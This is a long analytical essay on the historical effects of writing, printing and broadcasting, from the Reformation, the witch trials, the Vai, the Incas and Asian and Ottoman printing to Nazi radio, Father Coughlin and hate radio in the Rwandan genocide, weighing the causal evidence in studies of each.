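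Whole kingdoms provide the clearest evidence of what rulers could do. Rubin had to leave England, Spain, Italy and Scandinavia out of his main estimates because all the towns in each had the same religion. His 29-point estimate therefore applies to places where local influences could still affect a town's religion. In Austria, many cities had become Protestant by 1560, but the authorities later made them Catholic again, even though the presses were still there.

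Rulers also tried to control printing itself. In 1521 the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire banned Luther's works, but by about 1525 printers in 27 cities had produced at least 778 editions of his pamphlets. The ban was hard to enforce because power in the Empire was divided, and printers often put a false place of publication on their books.

Catholic censorship worked better later in the century, when the church issued indexes of forbidden books. *Freedom of the Press?* (2021), by Sascha Becker, Francisco Pino and Jordi Vidal-Robert, finds that these bans reduced the printing of forbidden authors and slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. The effects on knowledge and cities are less certain, because regions with strict censorship differed from others in many ways that could affect growth. But the drop in printing shows that censorship can work even when copying is cheap.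 Its success depended heavily on whether printers could move to towns beyond the censor's reach.

### Growth, language and science

According to Rubin, Dittmar found in 2011 that cities that adopted printing early grew faster in the following centuries. That study also used distance from Mainz, so it is open to the same objection. Dittmar's work on printers' deaths found that books that taught people how to do business had a uniquely strong relationship with growth. Cities apparently gained little from printing sermons. This fits the idea that printing helped growth by spreading useful skills, though cities with ambitious merchants would also have bought more of these business books.

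The Reformation changed printing in turn. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, found that religious printing in German instead of Latin rose sharply right after 1517. The rise was largest in Protestant cities but also occurred in Catholic ones, and printers made a similar switch in non-religious books. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Centers of Catholic and Protestant Printing (16th century)*, Protestants printed more than Catholics, particularly in languages that ordinary people spoke. Some of printing's apparent influence on the Reformation may therefore be due to Luther's decision to write for people who knew no Latin.

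Printing's effect on science also depended on other institutions. In a preliminary paper, *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, Dittmar (2019) found that professors' pay rose relative to skilled workers' wages after printing spread, and that science professors gained most. Scientific activity grew particularly in cities that had universities and political competition as well as printing. Universities and political competition had done little for science before the press arrived. These results suggest that printing helped science by making scholars more valuable to the universities that employed them, a mechanism Eisenstein did not stress.

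### The witch trials and the *Malleus Maleficarum*

Harari uses the witch-hunts to show that printing spread false beliefs along with true ones. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was much older, but the authorities had shown little interest in hunting them for most of the Middle Ages. In the fifteenth century, some theologians developed a more frightening theory, in which witches were conspiring with the devil to destroy Christian society rather than just troubling their neighbours.

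The best-known witch-hunting manual is the *Malleus Maleficarum*, which the German friar and inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published in 1487. Earlier books had discussed witchcraft as a moral problem. Kramer also explained how to investigate and convict a witch, and urged ordinary judges to do so using torture and hearsay that their courts would not normally have allowed. He added endorsements, including a decree from the pope. Printers in nine cities had produced 28 editions by 1650, at a time when most books had only one.

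Printing didn't create the theory or start the trials. In 1484, three years before the book appeared, Kramer took part in an investigation in Ravensburg that ended with the execution of two women. A local chaplain who had worked with him then moved to a nearby town and promoted a much larger hunt. Officials could evidently learn the method from each other, so the question is whether printing spread it further than they would have without it.

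Researchers tested this on 553 cities in central Europe, about a quarter of which held at least one witch trial. For each year from 1400 to 1650, they recorded whether a city held its first trial and how many editions of the *Malleus* had appeared in the previous ten years. The average was about 1.1 editions. When the number was one standard deviation higher, at about 2.8, the odds of a first trial were 29.7% higher. Trials were rare, so the absolute increase was small. If a city had a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding its first trial in a given year, the increase would raise it to about 1.3 in 1,000. The researchers call the association modest.

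A bigger problem with treating this as an effect of printing is that, in any given year, the number of recent editions was the same for every city. The 29.7% therefore comes from comparing times when printers had issued many editions with times when they had issued few, and anything else that changed across central Europe over the same period could have contributed. A comparison between places would be more convincing, but the researchers found that cities closer to where the book was printed were no more likely to hold trials. They reply that books are easily carried and that nobody knows where the copies went. This is reasonable, but it leaves the test without the evidence that could best have separated the book's influence from the mood of the time.

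Printers may have been responding to demand from people who already wanted to hunt witches, but that demand is unlikely to have been local. The researchers point out that only five of the nine cities where printers issued the *Malleus* had trials, and that three of those five had none after 1489. The demand could still have come from elsewhere, since printers could sell to customers in other towns.

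Neighbours had a clearer influence. A city was more likely to hold its first trial if there had been recent trials nearby or if it had more trading partners. An increase of one standard deviation in direct trade links was associated with 27.1% higher odds of a first trial. The researchers suggest that officials read or heard about the new theory, hesitated, and then acted once a similar town had done so. Witch trials were expensive and could be dangerous for those who started them, so officials were reassured when a neighbour's trial showed that they could act on the theory without getting into trouble.

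This resembles the way people decide whether to join a protest, except that protesters need others to turn up at the same time, while a magistrate could wait and see what others did. That may be why the link with the *Malleus* did not appear immediately after a new edition. Historical records support the idea that officials used the book. Members of Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 when they considered charges against local people, and authorities in Trier cited it to justify trials in the 1580s. By then, rulers could hire men who made careers as expert witch-hunters.

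Economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ instead argue that Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers, and that prosecuting witches advertised how well each could protect people from the devil. If so, persecution should have been worst where the churches competed hardest. The study of 553 cities partly supports this, since first trials were more likely after a decade with more battles between Catholics and Protestants. But trials were less likely in cities close to the fighting. Perhaps those cities had more urgent concerns, or perhaps religious change led to both the wars and the trials without either causing the other.

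Competition between churches also can't explain the earliest trials, which took place before Protestantism existed, though it may explain much of the later persecution, when Catholics and Protestants both hunted witches and printers issued a second wave of editions. The two explanations are compatible, because a church that wanted to show its strength against the devil could find instructions in Kramer's book.

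Government mattered too, but independent cities did not all follow the same pattern. Free and imperial cities, which answered to no local prince, had almost six times the odds of starting trials. Members of the Hanseatic League, a network of northern trading towns, had 82% lower odds, even though merchants ran many of them with considerable independence. These towns were further from where the *Malleus* was printed and from most of the religious wars, so it is hard to say whether distance or the scepticism of their merchants explains the lower odds.

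The researchers found no support for the popular idea that people blamed witches for bad harvests. Unusual temperatures and rainfall in the previous growing season did not make a first trial more likely. But their data leave out villages and small towns, where a failed harvest would have caused the most hardship and given neighbours the most reason to look for someone to blame.

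## Writing and printing outside western Europe

The towns in Rubin's data shared a church, a learned language and much of their law before any of them had a press, so comparing them cannot show how far printing's effects depended on that background. Societies elsewhere provide a harder test of whether a medium's form determines its effects. If it does, writing should have had much the same effects on the Vai of Liberia as on the ancient Greeks, and printing should have shaken religious authority in Korea and Constantinople as it did in Saxony.

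### The case that writing changes minds and institutions

Goody and Watt (1963) argue in *The Consequences of Literacy* that where nobody writes, people hand down their traditions in conversation and drop whatever has stopped being useful, so they can revise the past without noticing. The Gonja of northern Ghana explained their state by saying that its founder, Jakpa, had made his sons rulers of its divisions. In the version recorded around 1900, Jakpa had seven sons, one for each division that could supply the next king. Two of those divisions then disappeared, and in the version told sixty years later, Jakpa had only five sons.

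Writing prevents this kind of adjustment. In Nigeria, the Tiv settled disputes over rights and duties by reciting their ancestry, so British officials wrote the family trees down for use in court. Forty years later, the officials' successors were still consulting the lists, and the Tiv were complaining that the lists were wrong. The officials wanted to know who had descended from whom, but the Tiv were describing which groups now owed what to each other, and those obligations had changed. This is good evidence that a durable record can alter how an institution works, though here a colonial government was also imposing the record on people who had not asked for it.

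Goody, an anthropologist, and Watt, a literary scholar, also thought that the type of script mattered. Egyptian and Mesopotamian scribes had to learn about six hundred signs, and a Chinese reader needed at least three thousand. Literacy therefore stayed with small elites, who ran centralised bureaucracies and had an interest in keeping their skill scarce. The Greek alphabet was much easier to learn, and in the sixth and fifth centuries BC it helped produce what Goody and Watt considered the first literate society. According to Olson's *Language, Literacy, Mind*, they credited alphabetic writing with helping to separate history from myth and with modes of thought based on formal logic.

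Goody and Watt's own evidence shows that an easy script was not enough. The Hebrew alphabet had only twenty-two letters, without vowels, but the Hebrew scriptures took about six centuries to become a text that anyone could study. Goody and Watt accept that, besides its alphabet, Greece had weak central government, reviving trade and cheap papyrus from Egypt.

Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, argues in *Writing Is a Technology That Restructures Thought* (1986) that literate people think differently even when they are only talking. He challenges readers to think of the word "nevertheless" for two minutes without picturing any letters. He also claims that oral cultures have no "administration", meaning a distinct group that manages a complex society, because administration depends on documents and scribes.

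China achieved mass literacy by sending children to school, without giving up its characters, which Ong thought elitist. Ong warned against crediting writing with every change that followed it, but he was "quite certain" that China would adopt an alphabet if everyone there learned to speak Mandarin, because he thought most people could not spare the time to master the characters. Four decades later, most Chinese people speak Mandarin and nearly all adults can read characters, although they also use the Roman alphabet to teach pronunciation and to type.

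### What the Vai learned from their script

Schooling is also the main difficulty in testing Ong's claim about thought. In the 1960s, the psychologist Patricia Greenfield found that schoolchildren in Senegal were better than unschooled children at sorting pictures in several ways and explaining their choices. She suggested that written language had taught them to think abstractly. But the children who could read had also spent years answering teachers' questions, and that practice could explain the difference.

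Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a place where they could study literacy separately from schooling. The Vai, who live on the Liberian coast, had invented a script about 150 years earlier and passed it on without schools. A man who wanted to learn it usually asked a friend or relative. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by the researchers' laboratory, reports that about 20% of the Vai could read this script, 16% had some Arabic, mostly for reading the Qur'an, and 6% had learned English at school.

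In the first stage, described by Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, more than 700 adults answered questionnaires and took tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those in earlier research. The second stage tested whether readers understood language itself better. The results were mostly disappointing, so the researchers watched what people actually did with the script and designed new tasks around it. The main results were:

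| Task | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Sorting things into groups and reasoning from verbal premises | People with more schooling; readers of Vai did no better than people who could not read |
| Explaining what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence | Readers of Vai, by a small margin |
| Explaining a new board game to someone who has never seen it | Readers of Vai, by a wide margin |
| Repeating and understanding a sentence heard word by word | Readers of Vai had no advantage |
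| Repeating and understanding a sentence heard syllable by syllable | Experienced readers of Vai |
| Combining the sounds of pictured objects into new words | Readers of Vai, though others succeeded about half the time |

The successes match the ways the Vai used writing. They mostly wrote letters, which taxis carried between towns, so they had to explain things to readers who weren't there. One farmer said that a writer must first make the reader understand that he is being informed. People who knew the script did this when explaining the board game too, for example by saying at the start that it was a race between two players. Practice in reading the script also explains the result for syllables. The script does not mark tone or leave spaces between words, so a reader says a string of syllables aloud in different ways until it makes sense.

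The comparison is imperfect because nobody assigned people to learn the script, and a man who already explained things well may have been keener to write letters. But this would tend to exaggerate the effects of literacy, which makes the lack of any general improvement more convincing. Some people who could not read did as well as those who could on every task.

The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that learning a script transforms a person's reasoning. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a society accumulates texts over centuries. In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody argues that a fixed text lets people examine what someone has said with detachment and criticise it. Critics need a body of writing to work on, and the Vai had no tradition of producing texts for many readers. Scribner and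 Cole expected broader effects where people used writing for more purposes.

Writing helped Vai institutions in modest ways. Families recorded who had given what at a funeral because they would have to repay it, and at least one Muslim association had a written constitution and by-laws. Such records are useful to people who already cooperate. They did not develop into bureaucracies like those of Egypt or China, but the Vai lived under a Liberian government that was unlikely to welcome a rival.

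### How the Incas ran an empire on knotted cords

The Incas, by contrast, ran a large state without writing in the ordinary sense. When the Spanish arrived in 1532, the Incas ruled perhaps ten million people along some 4,000 kilometres of the Andes. They counted households, demanded labour from them, stocked storehouses and moved armies. Their officials kept the accounts on quipus, sets of cords hanging from a main cord.

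Most of the quipus that scholars can read record numbers in a decimal system. A knot's position on the cord shows whether it stands for units, tens or hundreds. To record 234, a quipu-keeper tied two knots near the top, three further down and, near the bottom, one long knot with four turns. A district official could also combine accounts. If three villages owed 40, 35 and 52 workers, he could tie 127 on his own cord. Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine reported in 2005 that in a group of quipus from Puruchuco, near Lima, some cords record the totals of numbers on others.

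A quipu cord could record the number 127, but it did not record in words what workers owed or why. The cord's colour and position probably supplied some of this information, and trained keepers supplied the rest. Spanish colonial courts accepted the keepers' readings as evidence. Some scholars think that certain quipus also recorded names or stories, which would bring them closer to writing, but nobody has convincingly deciphered one as a narrative.

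Ong was therefore wrong that administration requires writing. Quipus do not count as writing under his own definition, which requires a code that lets a writer fix the exact words a reader will produce. The Incas do fit the weaker claim that a large state needs some kind of durable record that officials can check and add up. This is close to Harari's point about bureaucracy and documents, but it concerns lists and totals more than stories.

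### Which came first, the state or the script?

The Incas were unusual, but not unique, in having a state without writing. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) covers 174 societies, 27 of which were states, meaning that they had at least three levels of authority above the local community. Of the 27 states, 21 had writing and 6 did not. Among the 147 societies without a state, only 16 had writing.

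Counting societies can mislead, because related ones are not independent. If one people with a state and a script splits into ten, they count as ten cases, although the combination arose only once. Opie and Atkinson dealt with this by placing the societies on a family tree of the world's languages and estimating how often each trait appeared along its branches. In their model, societies with writing became states at a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.02 for those without it. States adopted writing at a rate of 0.15, compared with 0.01 for other societies, so the influence seems to have run in both directions.

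They also found evidence that states may have wanted writing to record taxes. Grain is easy to tax because it ripens at a predictable time and keeps well, and a tax collector needs to know who has paid. Of the 30 societies that raised taxes, 12 had writing, compared with 5 of the 53 that didn't raise them. This evidence is thin, since tax data exist for only 83 societies. The model also assumes that peoples inherit institutions along with their languages, but they often borrow writing from neighbours. The researchers got similar results after allowing for some recent borrowing, but they don't claim to have settled the causes.

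Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, studied the order of events in 285 societies across 30 regions. They used Seshat, a database in which researchers record facts about past societies century by century. Earlier work had reduced 51 measurements to nine and found that these mostly rise together, so that a single scale of complexity captures 77% of the variation. Shin and colleagues examined a second dimension, which captures another 6%. A society scores higher on this dimension the more advanced its writing, texts and money are for its size.

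As societies became more complex, their average score on this second dimension fell, then rose, then fell again. This pattern suggests that societies first grow in size until they reach a Scale Threshold, where poor information holds them back. They then improve their records and money until they reach an Information Threshold, after which they can grow again. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold around 3600 BC and near the second around 2100 BC.

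The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence for it comes mainly from inspecting graphs, and it concerns a small part of the variation. It also fits the Americas badly. Cahokia, a large settlement near modern St Louis, approached the first threshold around 1200 without crossing it. Among the American regions in the sample, only the Inca region passed the second threshold, with a markedly low score for information. The Incas apparently did this without the writing and money that were supposed to make it possible. Quipus may have served the same purpose, in which case the database scores them too low.

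Shin and colleagues suggest that most American societies lacked writing because they never grew large enough to need it, perhaps because they had no animals that could carry heavy loads. In this explanation, societies must grow large before they develop writing, which then helps them grow further. However, the sample omits the Aztecs and the Maya, and the Maya fit this explanation poorly because they had a full writing system but lived in dozens of rival kingdoms.

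### The retracted study of moralising gods

A dispute over the same database shows how writing can distort the evidence about its own effects. Some scholars think that belief in moralising gods, who punish people for wronging each other, made large societies possible by helping strangers to trust one another. In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and his colleagues challenged this view in a study in *Nature*. According to a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, the study found that moralising gods followed the rise of societies of more than about a million people, and that shared rituals mattered more at the start.

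Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that the code for the original analysis had treated missing data as evidence that people did not believe in moralising gods. The database had no information about such gods for 490 of the 801 observations, or 61%, and most of these gaps came from smaller societies without writing.

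Dating a belief by the first text that mentions it can make the belief look too recent. Suppose a people begins to believe in a punishing god in the year 0, reaches a population of a million in 300 and acquires writing in 500. Archaeologists can estimate the population from ruins, but they cannot excavate beliefs. If researchers date the belief from the first text, it will seem to begin two centuries after the population reached a million, when it really began three centuries before. This happened with Hawaii, where the data place the first moralising gods at the arrival of Europeans, who wrote down what Hawaiians believed.

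The result reversed when Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown cases, and also when they kept the original method but dated each god's first appearance a century earlier. The original researchers retracted their *Nature* paper after their own reanalysis weakened its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch (2021), a website that follows withdrawn research.

The argument continued. Patrick Savage, a member of the original team, replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics had mishandled places where conquerors or missionaries brought the gods from societies that were already complex. Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2021) published a corrected study with more data, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and say that it confirms their main finding. The critics take a fairly cautious position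 in LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*, where they say that such beliefs "may have co-evolved" with large civilisations. The order remains in dispute, and the retraction does not prove that the gods came first.

Other work on Seshat needs similar scrutiny. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a 2026 review, includes eight quantitative studies of social complexity. Six used this database, so their agreement would be weaker support than it looks. This is less of a problem for Shin and colleagues, who did not study beliefs and used statistical estimates to fill gaps. But clay tablets survive far better than cords or palm leaves, so a state that kept its accounts on perishable materials may look as if it kept none.

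### Printing in China and Korea

Chinese printers were using carved wooden blocks by about 700. A copyist wrote out a page on thin paper and pasted it face down on the block. A carver cut away the wood around the characters, and a printer inked the raised characters, laid a sheet over them and rubbed the back with a brush, so he needed no press. Matteo Ricci, a Jesuit who lived in China from the 1580s, reported that one man could print 1,500 sheets in a day.

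The Chinese also had movable type long before Gutenberg. In the 1040s Bi Sheng made characters out of baked clay that a printer could rearrange for each page. Most printers stayed with carved blocks, which were cheaper for books they reprinted many times. Suppose that carving a page costs 100 coins and setting it in type costs 20. A carved block lasts for decades, but the typesetter breaks up the page to reuse the characters and has to spend another 20 coins on each reprint. The block is therefore cheaper from the sixth printing on. The typesetter also has to buy and sort many thousands of characters before he can begin. A bookseller who expected to print a popular primer in small batches for thirty years would do better to carve it.

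Buddhists were among the first to use printing heavily. They believed that copying scripture earned religious merit, so a donor could benefit from a thousand copies even if few people read them. The oldest dated printed book is the Buddhist *Diamond Sutra* of 868. Between 932 and 953 the government printed the Confucian classics, and by 983 state-sponsored carvers had cut some 130,000 blocks for the Buddhist canon.

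The civil service examinations then created a large market for books, because candidates had to know the classics and the approved commentaries. The historian John Chaffee estimates that about 79,000 men sat the local examinations in the early twelfth century and perhaps 400,000 by the middle of the thirteenth. Commercial publishers sold candidates textbooks and model essays, and later sold novels, almanacs, medical manuals and merchants' route guides to a wider public.

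In China, printing probably strengthened a shared narrative that the state favoured. An examination candidate in Sichuan knew that rivals two thousand kilometres away were memorising the same books, and that the examiners had memorised them too. He also had a strong incentive to learn the official interpretation, since an unorthodox one would not get him a job, however brilliant it was. A German monk who disagreed with the pope also faced dangers, but he could find a prince who stood to gain from supporting him.

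That difference helps explain why China had no Reformation. China had no pope to break with and no single church that controlled salvation. A family might hire Buddhist monks for a funeral, consult a Daoist priest about an illness and send its sons to study Confucius. For most of the period one emperor also ruled the main centres of printing, so a banned author could not easily move to a friendly neighbouring state. These explanations are reasonable but hard to test, because China is a single case and differed from Germany in many other ways.

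New religious movements did use print. Luo Qing, a former soldier, taught that people could find salvation without monks or temples. His scriptures were printed in 1509, eight years before Luther's theses. Officials in Nanjing banned them in 1618, but his followers kept reprinting them. His ideas influenced sects for centuries, but no ruler turned his teaching into law.

China did eventually have a far larger religious upheaval. Liang Fa, a block-carver who had become a Protestant, published a Christian tract in 1832. Hong Xiuquan picked up a copy when he went to Canton to take an examination. After failing the examination for the last time in 1843, he studied the tract and concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His Taiping movement set up its own state, printed its own Bible and fought the emperor until 1864, in a war that killed at least twenty million people. The tract evidently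 contributed, but the Chinese had been printing for more than a thousand years, so printing alone can't explain the timing of the war. Poverty, ethnic conflict and a weakened government had also given Hong an audience.

Korea is an even closer test of whether the medium's form matters, because it had metal type. Craftsmen pressed wooden letters into fine sand and poured bronze into the hollows. The oldest surviving book printed with metal type is a Korean Buddhist work of 1377, made 78 years before Gutenberg's Bible. In 1403 the king set up a royal foundry. Type suited the court, which wanted a few hundred copies each of many titles for its officials. The court did not want a book trade it could not supervise, and commercial publishing remained small for a long time.

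In 1446 King Sejong introduced an alphabet of 28 letters, and his scholars boasted that a clever man could learn it in a morning. Korea now had both the kind of easy script that Goody and Watt thought so powerful and movable type, which was about to spread in Europe. These technologies did not cause a revolution by themselves. Officials went on governing in classical Chinese, which protected their position, and the alphabet did not become the main script of government until 1894. It did spread among women and commoners, in letters, devotional books and novels. Protestant missionaries who printed Bibles in it in the 1880s found readers who already knew it.

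### Why Ottoman Muslims printed so late

Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Constantinople by 1493. Armenians set up a press there in 1567 and Greeks in 1627. But no Muslim printed books in Ottoman Turkish in the city until Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, obtained the sultan's permission in 1727. His first book appeared two years later. Presses had been in the capital for more than two centuries by then, so the delay came from the people and institutions around them.

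Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin (2012), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that the delay suited the sultans. A ruler can collect taxes more cheaply if his subjects think he has a right to rule, and Ottoman religious scholars were important in persuading them. These scholars owed much of their influence to their control of religious learning. If ordinary people could buy printed religious books, they might rely on the scholars less, and the sultan would lose some of the support the scholars gave him.

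Suppose, using invented figures, that printing would raise the sultan's revenue by 5 million coins a year through extra trade, but would also weaken his religious support and so raise the cost of collecting taxes by 10 million. He would lose 5 million by allowing it. Two centuries later, local notables have become influential and help the sultan collect taxes, so weaker religious support would cost him only 3 million, and he would gain 2 million by allowing printing. The decision changes even though the press and the scholars' wishes are the same in both periods.

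The argument also explains why sultans bought European guns without delay, since guns did not threaten the scholars. According to the three economists, kings in western Europe had come to depend less on the church before Gutenberg, so they had less reason to stop printers. Müteferrika's permit also fits the argument, because it excluded books on religious subjects.

The evidence that Ottoman sultans banned printing is weak, as Kathryn Schwartz shows in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). Many accounts claim that Bayezid II banned it in the 1480s and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death, but nobody has produced either edict. The story goes back to the French writer André Thevet, who told it in 1584, and later authors repeated it. In 1588, Sultan Murad III protected European merchants selling printed books in Arabic, Turkish and Persian inside the empire, which would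 be surprising if he considered such books a capital crime.

Few Muslims may have wanted to print, so there may have been little need for a ban. The empire had a large and respected trade in manuscripts. Arabic letters join up and change shape according to their position in a word, so a printer needed hundreds of pieces of type, and many readers found the printed page ugly. Printing grew slowly even after the sultan permitted it in 1727, which suggests that his refusal was not the only obstacle. Müteferrika printed just 17 titles by 1742, and after his death the press was idle for most of the next four decades. The historian Orlin Sabev has shown from the list of Müteferrika's estate that he had sold most of his copies, so he was not a failure, but few people rushed to imitate him. Printing spread widely among Ottoman Muslims only in the nineteenth century, when new schools and a growing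 bureaucracy needed books, and lithography allowed printers to reproduce handwriting.

The economists' theory could be true even if there was no formal ban. Someone who expected the authorities to disapprove might never have bought a press, and that decision would have left no record in the archives. The same is true of someone who expected no customers, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The limits on Müteferrika's permit are evidence that religious authority mattered, and his short list of titles suggests that demand did too. Nobody has yet measured how much of the delay each explains.

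### Which causal claims survive

These comparisons show that a medium's form does not determine its effects. In Constantinople, some people used the printing press for over two hundred years while neighbours with the same access ignored it. Korea had metal type and an alphabet but no political or religious revolution, and a thousand years of Chinese printing helped the state's orthodoxy at least as much as its opponents.

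A state can govern millions of people without writing, in Ong's sense of the word, as the Incas did. A lasting religious split does not require a printing press either, since Sunni and Shia Muslims divided many centuries before Muslims printed books. Very large states may still need durable records of some kind. No case here contradicts that, but six states without writing are too few to establish it, especially since nobody knows what records some of them kept.

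Claims that writing and printing contributed to change are better supported. Writing probably helped states tax and grow, and states gave people reasons to learn to write. Printing made it cheaper for a government, a sect or an individual, such as a failed examination candidate, to spread a doctrine. Who benefited depended on who had access to a printer and whether anyone could stop the printing.

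This last idea could be used to explain any outcome after the event, by calling the state strong if printing supported it and weak if printing didn't. To be useful, the idea has to yield predictions, such as that printing will unsettle authority most where printers compete for customers and rulers compete with each other. Dittmar and Seabold's results on rival printers in German towns support the first half of that prediction. The second half rests mainly on a comparison of two cases, a divided Germany and a united China.

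## Newspapers, radio, television and the internet

Luther's pamphlets spread as printers in one town copied those of another, so readers in distant places read them weeks apart. People who read a newspaper or hear a broadcast know that thousands of others are doing the same that day. In *Imagined Communities* (1983), the political scientist Benedict Anderson argued that this awareness helped make nations possible. The book is the best-known case for the idea that a medium created a new kind of shared narrative.

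### Newspapers and the idea of a nation

Anderson called nations "imagined" because no member ever meets most of the others, not because he thought nations were false. The extracts in New Learning Online's *Anderson on the Nation as Imagined Community* describe an American who has no idea what his fellow Americans are doing at any moment but is completely confident that they are there. In *Cultural Roots*, Anderson (1991) finds the same feeling in the tombs of Unknown Soldiers. Discovering the soldier's name would spoil the monument, presumably because a soldier without a name can stand for everyone's dead.

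According to a summary from Emory University, the growing book market favoured a few vernaculars that were easy to print, and reading them made people who spoke different dialects aware of the millions who shared their language. In a passage in LitCharts' *Print-Capitalism Quotes in Imagined Communities*, Anderson calls this process "largely unselfconscious", although politicians later imitated it deliberately. Newspapers then added a daily "mass ceremony", in which each person reads alone but is sure that thousands of strangers are doing the same, and can see some of them doing so on the train or at the barber's.

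Spanish America is a difficult case for Anderson's theory, although he thought nationalism began in the Americas. People from Mexico to Argentina shared a printed language but ended up in more than a dozen nations. Anderson answered that colonial officials spent their careers within one province, and that each province's newspaper reported local ships, prices and weddings. On this account, print reinforced borders that the empire had already drawn. But essays in *Beyond Imagined Communities* (2003), edited by Sara Castro-Klarén and John Charles Chasteen, object that the region had few newspapers before Napoleon's invasion of Spain in 1808 set off the struggle for independence. If so, newspapers are unlikely to have started that struggle.

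In 2010 the sociologists Andreas Wimmer and Yuval Feinstein tested Anderson's theory alongside its rivals, using data on 145 of today's states from 1816 until each became a nation-state. They found no evidence that mass literacy made the creation of a nation-state more likely. Nation-states appeared when nationalists became strong enough to overthrow or absorb the old regime, often after neighbouring nationalists had done so. This counts against the idea that print decided when nation-states arose. It is weaker evidence about national feeling, which can exist for decades without a state. Literacy rates also don't measure whether people read the same newspaper.

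Newspapers have had modest effects on elections in the United States. Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson reported in 2011 that between 1869 and 2004, a new daily newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, but partisan papers did not noticeably win votes for their party. Readers could often choose a paper they already agreed with, or disagree with what they read.

### German radio before and after the Nazis took control

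Radio offers a better test than newspapers because distance and hills affect who can receive a station, regardless of what people there want to hear. Germany is especially useful because the people in charge changed while the transmitters stayed in place. Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) estimated signal strength across the country and compared it with election results.

From 1929, the governments of the Weimar Republic broadcast pro-government political news and kept the Nazis mostly off the air. This slowed the growth of the Nazi vote in places with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party used the stations to campaign for the election five weeks later, and radio then helped the Nazi vote grow. Later broadcasts helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

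Radio's effect is hard to isolate mainly because the Nazis took over the police as well as the radio. Their national vote rose from 33.1% in November 1932 to 43.9% in March 1933, while stormtroopers were beating and arresting opponents. If this terror was worse in places that happened to have good reception, some of the difference in votes between places with good and poor reception would be due to terror rather than radio. Terror is a weaker explanation for why radio had worked *against* the Nazis a few months earlier.

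Antisemitic broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had a long history, as measured by events such as medieval pogroms, and they backfired where it had been historically weak. A government with complete control of the radio could therefore strengthen existing hatred but could not easily create it.

### Father Coughlin's broadcasts

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, had tens of millions of American radio listeners in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932, then turned against him, and later broadcast antisemitic and pro-fascist views. Tianyi Wang (2021) compared otherwise similar counties where terrain affected the signal differently. Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about two percentage points lower where exposure was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between a typical county and a well-covered one. The effect was larger in counties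 with more Catholics.

People in counties with good reception might have disliked Roosevelt anyway, so Wang compared the same counties before and after Coughlin changed sides, and got a similar result. Branches of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, were also more likely to form in places exposed to Coughlin's broadcasts, and people there bought fewer war bonds after he had left the air.

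These effects are large for one broadcaster, but Roosevelt still won over 60% of the vote and 46 of the 48 states, while the candidate Coughlin backed received about 2%. Americans could also hear Roosevelt on the radio, and Coughlin was apparently much better at weakening support for him than at building support for another candidate.

### Hate radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda led the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. An international tribunal later convicted its founders. The political scientist Scott Straus notes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that the genocide has become a textbook case of hate speech leading to violence.

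Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the station caused. RTLM had only two transmitters, and Rwanda's hills could block the signal to one village but not its neighbour. He compared each of 1,065 villages with others in the same district and measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage was associated with 12–13% more prosecutions. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to the broadcasts.

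Much of the estimated effect came from villages influencing each other. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that RTLM added 6,000 people to organised groups such as militias in the villages that received it and another 16,000 in villages nearby. Together they made up more than a quarter of the 77,000 people who took part in organised violence. Militia participation rose sharply only once reception covered most of a village. We would expect this if men joined because they knew that others had heard the same call, but Yanagizawa-Drott cannot separate this from other ways violence spreads.

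He also checked whether radio in general had raised the figures. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme government station, had no significant effect. A household survey that did not depend on the courts showed more deaths among the children of women in villages that received RTLM.

Other researchers still dispute the finding. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) used what they consider more accurate measures of coverage and participation. They found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with RTLM coverage, but that coverage had no significant link with how many people took part. They suggest that the station helped gather enough people to start the killing in a particular place.

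Gordon Danning, in FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, objects that radio reception is a poor measure of whether people listened. FIRE campaigns for free speech in the United States, but the objection still deserves an answer. Rwandans often gathered where the signal was good, and one militia member listened from the roof of his shop, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. Danning also found that leaving reception out of the statistical model barely worsened its predictions.

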